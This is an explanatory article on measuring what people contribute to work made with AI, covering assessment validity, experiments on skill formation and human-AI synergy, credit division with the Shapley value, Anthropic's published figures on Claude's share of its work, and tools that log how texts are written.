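# Measuring what a person contributed to work made with AI

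## Why finished work no longer shows what a person can do

People now write essays, programs and plans with artificial intelligence (AI), and a reader who has only the finished work can seldom tell who contributed what. Measuring human contribution means finding out what the person added. Universities need to know this before they award degrees, and employers before they hire. Courts and professional bodies have to decide who is responsible when the work is faulty. Researchers who study dangerous uses of AI ask a related question about uplift, which is how much access to an AI improves people's performance.

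Most of these AI systems run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The user starts this process with a prompt, which may be a one-line question or an entire assignment copied from a course page. The output is ordinary prose or code. A person can paste it in whole, retype it or rework it sentence by sentence, and the result usually looks the same to a reader.

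### From product to competence

An examiner who marks an essay has to infer the student's ability from it. The reasoning is roughly that people who do not understand a subject rarely write well-argued essays about it, and this student wrote a well-argued essay, so the student probably understands the subject. Understanding here stands for competence, which is what a person can do reliably across similar tasks, and one essay is only a sample of it.

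Test designers formalise this reasoning as evidence-centred design. *Generative AI as a Design Variable* (2026) explains that an evidence rule turns a feature of the work into a score, and a measurement model turns scores into beliefs about what the learner knows. A correct answer to a physics problem is evidence of a student's knowledge of physics only if the student used that knowledge to produce it.

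Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 80 percent of competent students can write a good essay unaided, and 10 percent of the others can. A good essay is then eight times as likely to come from a competent student, so an examiner who began with even odds should be about 89 percent confident that its writer is competent. If everyone can use a model, and 95 percent of the competent students and 90 percent of the others now hand in good essays, the ratio drops to 1.06 and the examiner's confidence to 51 percent. More of the essays are good, but a good essay is now almost no evidence of its writer's competence.

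The examiner's mark has lost validity as a judgement of the student. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, so the same mark can still be valid as a judgement of the essay. Reliability is consistency, which means that two examiners agree on the mark, or the same student scores about the same a week later. An assignment open to AI can still be reliable. Ten examiners may agree about an essay that a model wrote, and a student who uses the same model next week will probably get the same mark.

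*Validity matters more than cheating* (Dawson, Bearman and colleagues, 2024) treats validity as a larger concern than cheating, the focus of much of the argument about students and AI. Universities certify to society that graduates have reached certain outcomes, and cheating matters because it makes those outcomes hard to certify. If that is right, the same problem arises when students use AI openly and within the rules, because the examiner still can't tell what they can do alone. Before AI, students could already pay a ghostwriter or lean on a parent, but ghostwriters cost money and take time. In England, students can now frequently use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the skills under test, according to the Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026).

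It is harder to say how much poor performance the old formats now hide. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) describes a compulsory undergraduate course in which between 2.1 and 5.7 percent of students failed a take-home examination each year from 2021 to 2024. In 2025 a supervised, in-person examination with the same content and examiner replaced it, and 18.4 percent failed. Other things changed at the same time. The failure rate was also low in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, so some of the increase probably comes from the change in format.

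Even if steering a model takes skill, more skilled people may not hand in better work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small browser game. One group used a coding agent, which edits the files directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short generic snippets, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students who had done better on a background quiz built more accurate games with the chatbot, but background made no detectable difference with the agent because nearly everyone scored highly. A harder task might have separated them again. Despite their high scores, the agent users knew their own programs poorly. When asked which of two equivalent snippets came from their code, they chose correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the chatbot group and the 50 percent expected from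 guessing.

AI makes finished work a weaker signal of ability even for people who don't use it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts, which in April 2023 gave some members an AI tool that wrote cover letters tailored to each job. Before then, workers who sent closely tailored letters were more likely to get a callback. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell the two kinds apart. The tool may not account for the whole decline, since GPT-4, which could also write cover letters, had come out a month earlier. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise past jobs on the platform. The paper notes that this shift may favour established workers over newcomers.

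### Three questions that people confuse

Disputes about AI-assisted work tend to slide between three questions:

- How much of this product came from the person?
- What can the person do?
- Who must answer for the result?

How much of a piece of work a person produced, whether they have the skill to produce it, and whether they are responsible for it are separate questions. A senior engineer who accepts a model's program after reading it carefully may have written almost none of it, even though they could have written it all. A beginner who copies out the same program by hand may understand none of it. If the program loses a customer's data, the customer will want someone to answer for it, and counting the lines each party typed won't settle who that should be.

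Schools face the difference between the first two questions whenever they check who did a piece of work. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) separates checking that a student produced the work under stated conditions from checking that the student has the ability the work was meant to show. A student may hand in a correct program but be unable to explain the problem or adapt the solution.

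A claim about what a person can do also needs to specify whether they have AI help. Ability with AI (joint ability) and ability without it (solo ability) are poor guides to each other. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, found that people's scores with AI help systematically overestimated how well they did afterwards on their own.

Automation has seldom relieved people of responsibility for the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) notes that factory robots and accounting software moved workers from doing tasks to supervising them, and that people remained liable for errors. Someone can therefore be responsible for work they cannot check. This concern motivated the paper's experiment.

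### The Shen and Tamkin experiment

Their study, from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether programmers who use AI on an unfamiliar task still learn what they would have learned without it. They recruited 52 programmers through a crowd-work platform and randomly assigned 26 to each of two groups. All had more than a year's experience with the language Python, wrote it at least weekly and had tried AI coding assistants. None had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program work on one job while another is waiting.

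Everyone first did a short warm-up exercise without AI. They then had 35 minutes for two Trio tasks: writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and writing a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Both groups had written instructions and web search. The AI group also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution on request. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat 150 dollars. Finally, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI, worth 27 points, on finding faults in code, reading code and the concepts behind Trio.

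| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 26 | 26 |
| Finished the second task in time | 26 | 22 |
| Mean task time | about 23 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| Mean quiz score | 50% | 67% |

The quiz averages come from Anthropic's own summary of the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The times come from a reading of the paper's chart in The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, but elsewhere the paper gives the control group's time as 23 minutes. Either way, the difference in time was not statistically significant (p = 0.391, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten).

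The group without AI scored significantly higher on the quiz (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percent, but they and Anthropic both call it 17 percent, so the exact size is a little unclear; it was roughly a sixth of the marks. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen programmer from the group without AI would outscore a randomly chosen one from the AI group about seven times in ten.

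Judged by their finished tasks, the programmers in the AI group were slightly ahead, but they scored lower on the quiz. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, the skill a person most needs to supervise a model's code. Shen and Tamkin suggest this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, with a median of three errors compared with one in the AI group.

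Screen recordings showed large differences within the AI group. Four people had the assistant write everything; they finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent. Two others also had it write the code, but then questioned it until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the score. These groups are tiny and people chose how to work, so the recordings do not establish that asking questions caused the higher scores. They do show that a working program reveals little about its maker, even to someone who knows that AI wrote it.

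Telling people to work without AI doesn't ensure that they will. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants given that instruction used AI anyway. Firmer warnings lowered the figure only to about 25 percent. The researchers then moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings.

The experiment covers one library, about an hour of work and a quiz taken straight afterwards, so it doesn't show what happens over months on the job. Its assistant is also old for late 2026, when programmers commonly hand whole tasks to agents. Anthropic expects agents to have a larger effect on learning, and the browser-game study offers some support for this, since its students could barely recognise their own code.

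Other trials have had mixed results. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* reports a trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey, in which students who practised mathematics with unguided access to GPT-4 did 48 percent better on the practice problems than those without it. When everyone then sat an exam without AI, the GPT-4 group did about 17 percent worse. A version with guardrails raised practice scores further without the drop on the exam. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a supervised trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains went mostly to those who had used it for explanations. So AI help can either improve or weaken a person's own abilities, and an assessor cannot tell which from the work handed in.

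### Choose the quantity, gather evidence, decide

An assessor can't tell from the finished work alone what a person contributed, so they need other evidence, all of which has errors. A method's false positive rate is the fraction of honest or human-made cases that it wrongly flags. The base rate is the fraction of all the cases checked that should be flagged. When the base rate is low, even a method with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false accusations.

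Suppose a tool flags 80 percent of AI-written essays and 5 percent of human-written ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 80 of those and 45 of the other 900, so 36 percent of the flagged students are innocent. If only 20 are AI-written, the same tool flags 16 of those and 49 of the other 980, so about three-quarters of the flagged students are innocent.

Assessors should therefore choose what to measure before they gather evidence, because evidence that is good for one quantity may be useless for another. A complete record of keystrokes, for example, can show who typed a program without showing whether that person could write another. The evidence should suit the chosen quantity and preferably be of more than one kind. *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* (2026), which deals with engineering courses, advises reading records of the process alongside other evidence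 and not as a new stand-in for competence. Only then should assessors decide, taking into account the error rates and whom a mistake would harm. A university that starts with a tool it already owns, and then looks for what the tool might prove, is likely to measure something it did not need to know.

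## Choosing which human contribution to measure

Suppose a person alone scores 40 out of 100 on a task, an AI alone scores 70, and the two together score 75. The person's contribution could be 5, the pair's gain over the AI, or 40, the person's score without help. It could also be zero, if the AI wrote several drafts and the person only picked the best one. All three figures can be correct at once, and which one an assessor should use depends on the decision to be made.

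### Five quantities and their uses

| Quantity | In the example | A decision that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the content that came from the person | The scores do not show it | Whether a text satisfies a rule about AI-written material |
| Difference the person made, compared with the AI alone | 75 − 70 = 5 | Whether to keep a person in the process |
| Difference the AI made, compared with the person alone | 75 − 40 = 35 | Whether to give people the AI, or to restrict it |
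| Solo ability | 40 | Whether to certify someone who must sometimes work without AI |
| Joint ability | 75 | Whether to hire someone for a job done with AI |

The easiest of these to picture is the person's share of the content. An assessor can count the words, lines of code or edits that each party supplied, or use a finer measure based on how much information the person's prompts put into the text. But share is a poor measure of value. If the AI's drafts score 70 on average and the person picks one that scores 75, the person has improved the result by 5 points without writing any of the text. Someone who rewrites every sentence of a draft and leaves its score at 70 has a large share but hasn't improved the result.

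Joint ability can overstate what a job candidate contributes. The AI scores 70 by itself, so an applicant who scores 70 with it may have just pasted in the task and copied out the answer. An employer who wants to know what the applicant would add has to subtract the AI-alone baseline, which is the AI's score when given only the task statement. Statistical methods can also separate solo from joint ability across many tasks. A university that certifies nurses or engineers may care more about the 40 a person scores without AI, because its graduates will have to notice when the AI is wrong.

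Differences are harder to measure than scores. Nobody can do the same task for the first time twice, once with AI and once without, so researchers usually compare groups of people or give each person several similar tasks. The AI-alone baseline also changes with every new model. If next year's model scores 80 alone and the pair also scores 80, the person's measured contribution is zero, even if they work as well as before. The baseline also includes some human work, because a person chose the task and wrote the task statement, so the 5 points leave out whatever the person contributed by doing that well.

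### Dividing the credit

Some decisions seem to require a single division of the whole result. Two contractors who win a prize have to split the money, and a person may want to know what fraction of a joint success was theirs. The two differences in the example don't provide this division, because they add up to 40 and leave 35 of the 75 points unassigned. The two solo scores don't provide it either, because they add up to 110, which is 35 too many. These 35 points are the overlap between the person and the AI, which either could have supplied without the other.

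The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, deals with the overlap by imagining that the parties join one at a time and averaging what each adds over every possible order. Two parties have only two orders:

- If the person starts, they bring 40 and the AI then adds 35.
- If the AI starts, it brings 70 and the person then adds 5.

The person's average is (40 + 5) / 2 = 22.5 and the AI's is (70 + 35) / 2 = 52.5, which add up to 75. Each party gets what only it could add, plus half of the 35-point overlap.

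Shapley proved that this is the only rule that divides the whole result, treats interchangeable parties alike, gives nothing to a party that never adds anything, and gives the same totals whether one divides several tasks separately or together. These are good reasons to use it for splitting a payment, but they don't establish that the person contributed 22.5 points. A company that already has the AI would gain 5 points by hiring the person, while one that already employs the person would gain 35 by buying the AI. The Shapley value isn't useful for either decision, because it averages over both orders of arrival and only one of them applies to each company.

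The answer also depends on how the assessor values the result. Suppose a client pays only for work that scores at least 72. Work by the person or the AI alone earns nothing, while their joint work earns the full fee. Because both are now needed to earn the fee, the Shapley value splits it equally between them, even though all three scores are the same as before.

A contribution can also be negative. If the pair scores 60 instead of 75, perhaps because the person overrules good suggestions, the result is 10 points worse than the AI's alone. Yet the person's Shapley value is still (40 − 10) / 2 = 15, because it includes credit for what they could have done by themselves. A manager would be wrong to treat the 15 as a reason to keep the person involved.

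### Augmentation and synergy

Researchers who study people working with AI use two standards of success. Augmentation means the pair does better than the person alone, and synergy means it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The pair that scores 75 shows both. The pair that scores 60 shows augmentation without synergy, since it beats the person's 40 but falls short of the AI's 70.

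This second pattern is the usual one. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks as different as diagnosis and image classification, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

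The averages hide a lot of variation, and much of it depended on who was stronger to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy on different tasks:

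| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Difference the person made to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 points |

They suggest this is because people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI, while people who are poor at it override the AI when they shouldn't.

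Another weakness of the Shapley value is that it depends on the score given to the case where nobody does the work. For the hotel reviews, a score of zero makes the person's value (55 − 4) / 2 = 25.5 points, more than a third of the credit. But if half of the reviews are fake, a coin toss gets 50 percent right. Counting from 50, the person alone adds only 5 points, and their value drops to (5 − 4) / 2 = 0.5 points, almost none of the credit.

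Vaccaro and colleagues also found that pairs did 0.27 worse than the better party when choosing among fixed options, and 0.19 better when creating something open-ended such as text or images. The gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, because it was based on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. About 85 percent of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, and in over 95 percent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The result therefore applies mostly to people who act on an AI's advice, and less to someone writing a report or directing a coding agent.

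In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team later studied generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. Pairs in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task tended to do better on both comparisons, although this doesn't show that dividing the work was the cause. The agents may have misread some papers, since the team checked only 30 at each stage. The review also includes only peer-reviewed work, so the models in it are older than the ones people use now.

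Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9 percent, came with a measurement of the AI alone. The others can show that AI helped people, but not whether people improved on what the AI would have done without them. Studies of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon have the same limitation when they don't test the AI alone.

### Whether people can learn to add more

The typical experiment gives people little chance to find out when the AI is reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, recorded how each of the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis had set up its task. Usually people came for one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never learned which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants saw the correct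 answer after each case.

Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence that they differed from each other was tentative. The contrast was larger in experiments where the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, pairs scored 0.31 below the better party. With both, they scored 0.30 above it, though this estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can check them against what happened. Without that check, a persuasive explanation may lead people to accept a wrong answer.

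None of the experiments varied only feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways too. Still, the re-analysis is a reason not to treat a poor result from one session as a permanent trait. Someone who lowers the AI's score by 4 points on their first day may raise it after a month of seeing its mistakes.

### Rescues and spoiled answers

For yes-or-no decisions, it is possible to say exactly when a person improves on the AI. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, record whether the person's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right or wrong. Assume for now that when the person and the AI agree, the final decision follows them. Then only disagreements matter, and the pair achieves synergy if and only if two conditions hold:

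- When the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than wrong.
- When it sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than wrong.

The first condition makes the pair better than the AI, because the person corrects more of its wrong answers than they replace right ones with wrong ones. The second makes the pair better than the person. High accuracy by either the person or the AI does not guarantee synergy. A person who is right 60 percent of the time can improve an AI that is right 90 percent of the time if they overrule it mostly when it is wrong.

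Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven sets of medical decisions in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions from scans with help from a simulated AI. The radiologists alone were right 76 percent of the time, the AI 80 percent and the final decisions 77 percent. The counts show where the radiologists' contribution went wrong:

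| What happened | Decisions | Effect compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist kept a right diagnosis against a wrong AI | 202 | +202 |
| Both were wrong at first, final decision right | 1 | +1 |
| Radiologist kept a wrong diagnosis against a right AI | 238 | −238 |
| Both were right at first, final decision wrong | 11 | −11 |

The total is −46 out of 1,548 decisions, a loss of about 3 percentage points. The 202 rescues show that the radiologists knew things the AI did not, so a hospital that looked only at the total might wrongly think them useless. Looking only at the rescues would also mislead the hospital, by making the radiologists seem indispensable. A better way of settling disagreements might keep most of the rescues and lose fewer of the AI's right answers.

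Three of the seven sets showed synergy. In the largest case, orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays reached 88 percent accuracy with the AI, against 79 percent alone and 78 percent for the AI alone, though there were only seven of them and 12 images. In the other four sets, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians, whether they worked alone or with it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts fit that explanation poorly, because the clinicians seem to have trusted the AI too little. In all four sets, they kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right more than five times as often as they gave up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

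### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic now publishes figures on how much of its own work AI does, and these can look contradictory because they measure different quantities. Its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to a company stock-market filing reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief. This figure measures the share of content Claude wrote and leaves out who decided what to build, chose between versions and checked the result.

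Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. These percentages are a rough guide to what people contributed, because they don't show how much each decision mattered.

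The study also shows how measuring a person's share of the content can mislead. Claude wrote about 600 words per prompt in sessions where the person seemed to be a novice at the task, and about 3,200 in sessions with apparent experts. So unless experts write much longer prompts, they supply a smaller share of the text. Yet their sessions were about twice as likely to end in a success the researchers could verify, for example through passing tests. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which may exaggerate the link between them.

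Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports a second Anthropic figure, much lower than 90 percent: Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. It collaborates on more than 90 percent. Huamani's *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) defines leading as being able to complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision, and collaborating as doing large chunks of it under close direction. The levels come from a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which rates research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates them.

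According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic applied the scale by drawing about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and documents and sorting them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The 26 percent is therefore the share of work that Claude leads, based on how closely people direct it, as rated by Anthropic's own model. A person still sets the goal and supervises in every task that Claude leads, and the figure doesn't measure how good those goals are.

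None of these shares shows how much AI changes the pace of research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate this from Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR's researchers believe much of the increase is due to AI. According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. METR could not observe how Anthropic would have done without AI, so it had to rely on judgement. Outsiders can check little of that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted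 most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative.

Anthropic also reported in its filing that the code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 level, a far larger increase than a doubling. One reason for the gap may be that writing code is only part of research. If coding took half of a team's time and AI made it instantaneous, the other half would take as long as before, so the team could finish at most twice as many projects of the same kind. Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses a similar model to argue that an earlier Anthropic figure for code output overstated the gain in research, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

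METR estimated how much AI adds to the work of Anthropic's researchers. How much the researchers add to Claude's work is a separate quantity, and measuring it would require projects in which Claude received only a research goal. Anthropic says that Claude works fully autonomously on none of the measured tasks, but this does not establish how much the researchers add, because a company may supervise work for safety even when supervision does not change the result.

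## Recording how the work was made

To find out which words a person wrote or which decisions they made, an assessor needs a record of the work in progress, known as a process log. Some logs record only when a writer pressed each key, while others link every change in a document to the request that led to it. Somebody usually has to start the log before the work begins. Thibault and Sorokin (2024), in *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments*, point out that nobody can extract keystroke data from a finished file. Thibault works at Cursive Technology, the company behind the logging tool the article introduces.

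Writers' memories are a poor substitute for a record of the work. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) cites a study in which people misremembered, a week later, whether ideas and text had come from them or from an AI, and were least accurate when both had worked on the text. Feeling more ownership of a text also doesn't mean having written more of it. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote with an AI that suggested one sentence at a time. When the AI imitated a writer's style, people felt the text was more their own, by about 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, but they also incorporated about 5 percentage points more AI text.

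### Keystroke timing

A keystroke log records which keys the writer pressed and when each was pressed and released. A program can use the log to rebuild the text and calculate what fraction of the finished characters the writer typed. Sentences retyped from another source count the same as original ones, so researchers have looked for differences in typing rhythm between composing and copying.

In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026), who works at the company Writerslogic, explains how typing rhythm differs between composing and copying. People who compose stop to plan, often for one to five seconds, and then type in bursts with a tenth or a fifth of a second between keys. People who copy have less to plan, so their speed depends mostly on how fast they can move their fingers. Condrey scores each word for difficulty,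 for example by how unexpected it is after the words before it, and calculates the rank correlation between this score and the pause before the word. A value of 1 would mean that harder words always came after longer pauses, and 0 would mean no relationship.

Condrey reports correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. The two ranges come from different datasets, so the people and tasks also differed. A classifier that used seven features of typing rhythm had an AUC of 0.83 when tested on essays by 4,971 writers. This means it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of sessions, one composed and one copied or faked, 83 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing.

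Other studies report higher figures. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) describes one classifier that detected copying with over 95 percent accuracy in a controlled experiment, and another that exceeded 90 percent in a large-scale assessment. But if only 5 percent of students copied, and a classifier was right 95 percent of the time about both copied and original writing, half of the students it flagged would be innocent.

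Accuracy also varies with the writers and the task. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) recorded students answering questions by themselves and then with ChatGPT. Some typed out its answers word for word, and others reworded them. A model that combined keystrokes with the text had F1 scores between 64 and 96 percent on writers and texts that were new to it. F1 is an average of the share of flagged cases that are real and the share of real cases that the model catches. Everyone wrote unaided first, so practice may explain some of the difference in typing rhythm.

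In any language, keystroke timing can show that a person typed a text but not that they composed it. In *Detecting contract cheating using learning analytics* (2019), 62 students wrote freely, copied out someone else's text and copied out their own. Their bursts and typing speed separated free writing from both kinds of copying, so a student who types up their own handwritten draft could look like a cheat. Most of this research covers alphabetic languages. *Decoding Chinese Pinyin Keystrokes by Comparing Transcription and Composition Tasks* notes that people typing Chinese enter the sound of a word and then choose the characters, so the findings may not transfer to them.

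### Revision history

A revision history stores successive versions of a document. Google Docs keeps one automatically, and programmers use Git, a system that saves a project's files each time they record a change. A program computes each person's share of the text by comparing each version with the next, crediting every new word to whoever was editing at the time, and counting the words that remain in the final version.

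Comparing saved versions works well if the person and the AI take turns and someone saves a version at each handover. Otherwise, one saved change may include a paragraph the writer typed, another they pasted and several AI corrections. The versions also don't show how one wording became another. As Xiao notes, correcting a word can leave the same two versions as deleting it and independently writing a replacement.

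### Labels for typed, pasted and AI-written text

An authorship-tracking editor avoids some of this guesswork by labelling text as it arrives. One example is Grammarly Authorship, which is available in the company's free and paid plans. According to Grammarly's launch statement, the tool distinguishes typed text, AI-generated or AI-modified text, pasted text, and corrections by Grammarly or a spell checker. The writer can share a percentage for each source, a colour-coded copy of the text and a replay of the whole session. In the Tech & Learning article *Grammarly Authorship*, a journalist who tried the tool reports that it labelled both typed and AI-generated text correctly, though one trial isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

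Grammarly Authorship labels some text "Unknown". According to Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025), this includes anything the writer typed before switching Authorship on, anything pasted from a program other than the web browser, and text that Google Docs' own AI generated inside the document. Unknown text isn't evidence for or against the writer, so an assessor should treat the share the writer typed as a range. If a report labels 50 percent of an essay as typed, 20 percent as AI-generated and 30 percent as unknown, the writer typed between 50 and 80 percent of it.

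Humanly is a free research system with an editor that records how students write (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, *Humanly*, 2026). A teacher first sets the rules, including whether students may use AI and for what. The editor then logs 27 kinds of event, such as typing, deleting, pasting, leaving the window and asking the built-in AI to improve a sentence. At the end, Humanly issues a certificate with the shares of the text that were typed, pasted and AI-assisted, the rules that applied and a replay of the writing. Readers can use a digital signature to check whether anyone has altered the signed parts.

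Zhu and colleagues surveyed 30 people in each of three roles. On a five-point scale, people who read certificates rated them 4.36 on average for fairness and trust. Writers averaged 3.73 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety. Some writers disliked being recorded in such detail. The readers looked at static screenshots, so their ratings don't show whether they would judge a disputed essay correctly.

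Humanly can also estimate whether a person or an AI agent did the typing. In a test, it flagged 17 of 20 agent sessions and none of 17 human ones. But 17 human sessions are too few to show that the false positive rate is low. Even if the true rate were 16 percent, a test of that size would have about a one in twenty chance of producing no false alarms. The estimate also doesn't show whether a human typist was composing or copying. Zhu and colleagues describe the certificate as a record of activity inside Humanly, not a verdict on authorship, because it can't rule out help from elsewhere.

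### Prompt transcripts

A prompt transcript records a person's prompts and the AI's answers. It can show that an idea came from the person even when the AI wrote every sentence about it, which a label on the text can't do. But it doesn't record thinking done away from the screen or help from other people or programs, and it doesn't show whether the person read the answers. Transcripts collected in uplift trials have the same gaps.

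Hoque, Shelton and colleagues built HaLLMark, a research text editor that uses GPT-4 and links the transcript to the document (*The HaLLMark Effect*, 2023). When a writer pastes in part of an answer, HaLLMark highlights the words as AI-written and attaches the prompt. It counts any words the writer then edits as the writer's own. The writer can also mark text by hand as AI-influenced, because Hoque and colleagues found no reliable way to detect that influence automatically.

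They had 13 creative writers spend 20 minutes on a short story with HaLLMark and 20 on another with an ordinary chat window:

| | Ordinary chat | HaLLMark |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written share of the story | 13.66% | 3.48% |
| Prompts asking for new text | 5.66 | 6.29 |
| Prompts asking for edits | 2.65 | 2.86 |
| Comfort with publishing under their own name (1 to 7) | 3.39 | 4.92 |

The writers asked the AI for similar amounts of text either way, but they left much less of its wording untouched when they could see the percentage. One said that it "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine". So a visible measure can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure, which matters when a rule depends on the number. Hoque and colleagues cite guidance from the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, that limits AI-generated text to 5 percent without explaining how to measure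 it. The average story written with HaLLMark would meet that limit, but the average story written with the ordinary chat would not.

### Suggestions, requests and the changes they led to

Some editors store each suggestion separately, along with what the writer did about it. For example, *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), an experiment on writing about gratitude, logged every suggestion that appeared and whether the writer accepted, dismissed or ignored it. This lets an assessor calculate an acceptance rate as well as a share of the words. An ordinary revision history would not record a suggestion that the writer rejected.

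In InkSync, which Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) describe in *Beyond the Chat*, the AI proposes small edits inside the document. For each edit, the system records the original words, the proposed replacement, the feature that produced it and whether it adds new information. An audit view highlights the AI's words that remain in the final version so that someone else can check them.

The fact that a writer accepted an AI's suggestion doesn't show that they checked it. In one experiment, 35 people edited emails for a fictional travel agency, and the researchers deliberately made about half of the AI's suggestions wrong. Without help, people kept out only 23.4 percent of the wrong suggestions. When the editing tool InkSync warned them about new information and offered searches to check it, they kept out 43.5 percent. When there was also an audit afterwards, people kept out or found 73 percent.

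AI agents make the log harder to interpret, because one instruction can lead to dozens of changes across several files. Existing coding agents often save a checkpoint for each prompt, but a single prompt may combine several requests. Xiao's system, Reactant, separates them. The writer puts a short instruction into the document beside the passage it concerns, such as "shorten". The agent carries out the instructions one at a time, and Reactant stores for each one:

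- the exact wording and location of the request
- the version of the document before and after
- the name of the AI, where available
- a list of the words that the agent added, deleted or transformed into other words.

A separate program checks that the listed changes turn the earlier version into the later one. It can't check the agent's account of which old words became which new ones, or whether the agent understood the request. Reactant labels changes made outside it as "unbound". A person may have typed them or pasted them from somewhere else. Xiao used Reactant to write the introduction to the paper about it. Of the introduction's 62 recorded versions, 38 followed a request, 23 were unbound and one was the starting text.

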